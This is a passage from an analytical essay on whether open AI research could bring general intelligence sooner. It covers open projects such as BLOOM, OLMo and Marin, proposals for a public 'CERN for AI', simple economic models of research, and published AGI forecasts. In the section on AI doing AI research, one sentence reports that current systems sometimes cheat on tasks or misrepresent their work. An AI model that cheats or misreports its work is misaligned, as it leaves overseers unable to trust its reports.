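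BLOOM did about as well as the original GPT-3 and worse than newer models on HELM, a set of mostly English tests from Stanford. The comparison is a little unfair because BigScience trained BLOOM in 46 languages, and only about 30% of its text was English. The model was also too big for its compute budget. DeepMind published the Chinchilla results the month BLOOM's main training run began. Those results implied that BigScience should have trained a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. It was too late to change the design, but the team trained BLOOM on an extra 25 billion tokens.

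The project also gave its contributors experience in building a large model. *BLOOM* (2022) lists them by the work they did, including architecture, engineering and evaluation. One of the engineers, Max Ryabinin, later helped write the report on INTELLECT-1.

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, has released its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can check whether a test question was in the training data. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, released in March 2025, on about 6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is about 1/400 of the compute estimated for Grok 4, which came out four months later. Ai2 reported that the model beat GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small model from the previous year, on a set of standard tests.

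Marin, a project that Stanford researchers started in 2025, does its research in public. Anyone can propose an experiment on its website, reviewers comment on the plan, and the results stay visible even when the idea fails. Marin's developers trained its first main model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 12.7 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. They reported that it beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 tests. Google supplied the chips through a research programme, so even this very open project depends on a company for compute.

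### A CERN for AI

Some researchers and politicians want governments to build a much larger computing facility. They often compare it with CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of a particle collider that none of them would build alone. In 2023 the German non-profit LAION, which publishes open datasets, called for an international facility with 100,000 AI processors. Several later plans have included budgets.

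| Plan | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| US government and Nvidia funding for Ai2 (2025) | $152 million over five years | $30 million |
| US task force's plan for a national AI research resource (2023) | $2.6 billion over six years | $430 million |
| European Commission's fund for AI "gigafactories" (2025) | €20 billion | No fixed period |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI (2025) | About €30–35 billion over three years | €10–12 billion |
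| For comparison, OpenAI's research compute in 2025 | About $9 billion (Epoch's estimate) | $9 billion |

Only the last of the plans, from a Brussels think tank, would give one public project about as much money each year as OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. The European fund is large, but the Commission wanted several sites with about 100,000 chips each. Companies and researchers would share them, so one open project would get only part of that capacity.

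Such a site takes time to build, and frontier compute is growing fivefold a year. A machine designed to match the largest run would be 25 times too small if it opened two years later. CERN doesn't have this problem, because no company is trying to build a better collider. A public AI laboratory would have to buy chips every year and pay its researchers enough to keep them from leaving for companies.

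A publicly funded project may also be closed. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international AI consortium that would be highly secure and the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced systems. Governments that fear misuse might well prefer that model. A CERN for AI would then gather a lot of compute without testing the openness claim.

A smaller budget can still pay for useful models. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That run took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the 6ND formula, counting only the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token. This is nearly seven times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The $152 million for Ai2 would cover 27 such runs. Public projects can therefore afford models at the level of V3, but developing one costs more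 than its final run because it also requires staff and failed experiments.

### Why companies give their weights away

The most capable open-weight models have come from companies, which train them alone and release them when they are finished. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of one such company, DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that Liang also founded, so it had less need than most start-ups to earn money from its models straight away.

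Other companies release weights to help sell something else. The French company Mistral sells support and customised models to businesses, some of which want to run AI on their own computers. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run models, which helps explain why it publishes its own models and supports Ai2. Releasing weights also helps Chinese companies find users abroad, because a foreign business can run the model without sending its data to China.

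DeepSeek and Mistral still withhold their training data and most of the code for the full training process, although DeepSeek does publish detailed papers. Publishing the data could reveal how a company selected it and expose the company to copyright claims.

Meta shows how these motives can change. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing Llama did not hurt Meta because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. But he had told Patel in April 2024 that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made, and in July 2025 he wrote that it would need to be careful about what it released. Meta ended its policy of opening its best models in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed, though it could still release smaller ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

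Mistral has moved in both directions. It kept the weights of its first Mistral Large model closed in February 2024, then released Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025. Releasing weights is most attractive to a company that is behind, because it gains users and attention while giving up few sales. A leading company has more to lose, especially if other firms can host its model and charge less because they didn't pay for the training. So companies could go on releasing weights for years, even if no single company does so throughout, but that gives little reason to expect the best model in the world to be open.

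Much of the distributed work depends on weights released by companies too. QwQ-32B, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air came from Chinese companies, which paid for the pre-training. If those companies stopped releasing weights, open projects could keep using the old ones, but their newest starting points would be models such as OLMo and Covenant-72B.

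## How much each route could change the date of general intelligence

An open project could make general intelligence arrive sooner even if it never trains the best model, as long as the companies that train the best models use what the project publishes. To estimate how much sooner, forecasters need a model of how research leads to better methods.

### A simple model of research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write a version for AI laboratories:

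rate of improvement in A = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>.

- A is the quality of a laboratory's methods. Doubling A doubles the effective compute of the same chips.
- K is research compute, which the laboratory spends on experiments.
- L is the work of its researchers.
- F combines K and L into one measure of research effort.
- λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.
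- φ sets how past progress affects the next step. Below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find.
- θ is a constant for overall productivity.

If φ is 0 and λ is 1, the same effort adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the last. To keep A growing by a steady percentage, a laboratory has to keep adding researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI methods and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. On those figures, doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.

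If research effort doubled permanently, methods would therefore end up about twice as good at any given date as they would otherwise have been. This lead would not keep growing, because later improvements are harder to find.

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, each laboratory has its own A and learns nothing from the others. With full openness, every laboratory could start from the best A available. More people could contribute to L, and they would duplicate less work. Openness would not directly increase K, but laboratories would waste less of it if they read about each other's failed experiments.

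### Whether researchers can stand in for compute

If a laboratory gained many more researchers but no more chips, its progress would depend on how well people can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually holds everything back. This table is an illustration that gives the two inputs equal weight and keeps compute fixed:

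| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 320,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They had 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. In their first version, they measured research compute in raw FLOP and got σ = 2.58, which implies that people can easily replace compute.

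The second version counts how many experiments of nearly frontier size a laboratory could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it spends on training. This gives σ = −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions give different results because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

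The data aren't enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, which means the second version holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant. The first result depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

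*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips, roughly 1/8,000 of what OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. About half of the 36 would have been possible for researchers limited to GPT-2's training compute, and about half for researchers limited to eight H100 chips.

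Small groups could therefore have found many of the methods that large models now use. But Barnett counted only the experiments in each paper, leaving out failed attempts and most later work showing that a method still helped at large scale. He also could not include secret methods and did not study reinforcement learning.

The compute used in these experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If that continues, the experiments behind a typical idea will use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028. This would cost about $2 million at $3 per GPU-hour, with H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Frontier training runs have grown faster, about fivefold a year, so the published experiments have become smaller relative to the frontier. This is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which useful experiments must grow in step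 with the largest models.

### If scale is enough

The first worked case is an illustration in which general intelligence needs only more effective compute. Suppose that this grows 15-fold a year, 5-fold from compute and 3-fold from better methods, which is within the range of the estimates described earlier. If openness multiplies effective compute once by m, it saves

ln(m) / ln(15) years.

Raising effective compute by 50% brings general intelligence forward by 0.15 years, or just under two months. A tenfold increase brings it forward by 0.85 years, or about ten months. To bring it forward by five years, open research would have to raise effective compute about 760,000-fold.

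Openness could have a larger effect if it raised the yearly rate at which methods improve. Suppose they improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. If general intelligence needed 10,000 times today's effective compute, it would arrive in 2.4 years instead of 3.4. Openness would save only a year because, at the threefold rate, growth in compute already accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute on that scale.

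The savings are larger if compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, a one-time tenfold gain would save about 15 months, and methods that improved twice as fast would save nearly two years. Such a slowdown is possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

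### If an idea is missing

The second illustration assumes that no amount of scale is enough until someone finds one particular idea. Researchers have the same chance of finding it each year, and it would take them ten years on average. If openness doubles the rate of discovery, the average wait falls to five years, and the chance of finding the idea within five years rises from 39% to 63%.

Openness might speed up discovery by much less than a factor of two. If the rate rose by only 30%, as citations to papers on DuPont's mice did, the average wait would fall by 2.3 years, to 7.7 years.

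| What is missing | What openness does | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only scale | Raises effective compute by half | just under 2 months |
| Only scale | Doubles research effort, which doubles the quality of methods | 3 months |
| Only scale | Raises effective compute tenfold | 10 months |
| Only scale | Makes methods improve twice as fast for good | 1 year |
| One idea | Raises the rate of discovery by 30% | 2.3 years |
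| One idea | Doubles the rate of discovery | 5 years |

The effect of openness on the date therefore depends largely on whether ideas are missing. People who think scale is enough can disagree widely about how much sharing helps and still give nearly the same date, while the same disagreement changes the date by years among people who think an idea is missing.

Even a small chance that general intelligence requires a missing idea can greatly increase the average time that open research would save. A forecaster might put that chance at 20% and think that scale is otherwise enough. If openness doubled research effort, it would save five years in the case where an idea is missing and three months in the case where scale is enough. The average is 1.2 years, and one year of that comes from the less likely case.

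The missing idea may also need a large computer to work. If researchers found it next year but the necessary compute was still 3.4 years away, finding it sooner would save no time. Allowing for this reduces the five-year saving to about 4.6 years, so the need for compute matters only if the wait for it is long or the idea is easy to find.

### How the savings could shrink

If scale is enough to reach general intelligence, openness could delay it by reducing investment, as Bostrom feared. Slowing the growth of compute from fivefold to fourfold a year would push the date back by nearly four months, more than the three months gained by doubling research effort. If general intelligence requires an idea that is still missing, openness would save time unless companies cut their research so sharply that total effort fell by at least half.

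A bigger problem for open collaborative research is that some ideas need large experiments. Suppose half of the ten-year wait is spent finding the right approach and the other half waiting for time on a large enough computer. Doubling the number of people who propose ideas would then save 2.5 years instead of five. It might save even less if the extra proposals made the queue for the computer longer.

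Both cases also assume that people do the research. AI systems now do some of it, and the most capable ones are inside closed laboratories.

### AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It estimates that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures appear in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

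More code and compute don't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Anthropic also tested judgement, by comparing its models' choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. All of these measurements come from companies that benefit from appearing to be ahead.

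Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but an earlier METR study found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

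AI research could keep speeding up without more people or chips if each improvement in AI made the next one easy enough to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold using Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Making methods roughly 15% more efficient raises a model's score on the index by about one point. If that extra point increased research effort by at least 15%, the greater effort would produce the next 15% improvement, and the process could sustain itself.

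Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If research became four times as productive over that period, productivity rose by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. If it doubled, the top of METR's range, the rise was about 4% per point. But these are averages since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

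Other calculations put the process closer to sustaining itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates two requirements: AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and the same chips must do more and more of that work. Existing data suggest that the first is easier to meet. A value above 1 is enough to meet the second, and the estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't be used to answer the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

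Chan and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that, once AI did all the research, each doubling of effort would more than double the quality of methods. If that continued and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. But they consider the evidence mixed on whether limited compute would hold research back. If experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models, the limited data suggest that automating research could not produce this acceleration on its own.

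AI systems that do research may help less with finding a missing idea than with making steady improvements. They do best at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think these systems might remain weaker at major breakthroughs, including methods that let a model learn efficiently in a new environment, which is close to what Sutskever believes is missing. They also point out that an AI system could still find such a method while trying to improve a benchmark score.

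If AI becomes good at finding new ideas, openness will save less time. Suppose AI quadruples the rate of discovery, cutting the average wait for the missing idea from ten years to 2.5. Doubling that rate through openness then saves 1.25 years instead of five.

Openness might not double the rate in those conditions, because the companies with the most chips could run the most AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reaches expert level without costing more to run. Outsiders could also run open-weight models as researchers, but far fewer of them. They would have the best chance of making a difference by trying approaches that the companies' systems neglect.

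### What published timelines assume

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research and whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In the scenario, progress comes from inside a few closed organisations, and general intelligence arrives without much help from openness.

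*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* objects that such scenarios leave out open models. It points out that companies were still releasing powerful open-weight models, and that the scenario did not explain why these would stop mattering. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his team had limited space and argued that open models would be about a year behind, which during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance". Asked for evidence, he pointed to the scenario's research on how fast AI would improve. He said he was not confident about what would happen with open models.

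The critic mainly feared that terrorists or hostile governments would misuse open models, so the exchange barely addresses whether published methods would change the date of general intelligence. Kokotajlo's answer is also strongest if AI research accelerates sharply. If progress stays near its recent rate, a competitor that is a year behind can still find a useful idea.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also expected closed laboratories to widen their lead. He wrote that nearly all progress in frontier methods happened inside them and that they had "stopped publishing their advances". According to *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, much of his forecast depended on keeping those methods and the models' weights secret. Epoch's estimate that open-weight models were only about four months behind in May 2026 counts against that prediction, but it doesn't show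 whether the closed laboratories would have progressed faster by sharing.

Forecasts differ more in their assumptions about missing ideas. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, AI still needs breakthroughs as important as the transformer, researchers make one every few years, and AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. In the fast one, researchers make at least one such breakthrough a year, and general intelligence could arrive after the end of 2028.

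Suppose that four breakthroughs remain and each depends on the one before. At one every three years, they would take 12 years, and if open research doubled the rate of discovery, it would save six. At one a year, they would take four years, and doubling the rate would save two. Open research could therefore save more time if breakthroughs are slow to come.

Part of that slow scenario already looks too pessimistic. In it, AI has particular difficulty with problems that take people more than a few hours, but METR's 50% time horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, though, so someone who expects slow progress can still argue that work with unclear goals or no right answer requires new ideas.

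The newer forecasts of fast progress rely more on extending measured trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to METR's newer set of tasks. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both milestones come before general intelligence, and neither forecast would hold if progress on longer tasks stopped until someone found a new idea.

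Other forecasters have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 in which AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. The survey predates most of the gains that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, so people could reasonably give higher figures now.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date than Kokotajlo's, for a more demanding milestone. It uses 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the model behind Kokotajlo's forecasts. One of those 33 determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year difference is more than four times the time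 saved by doubling the rate of discovery in the second worked case.
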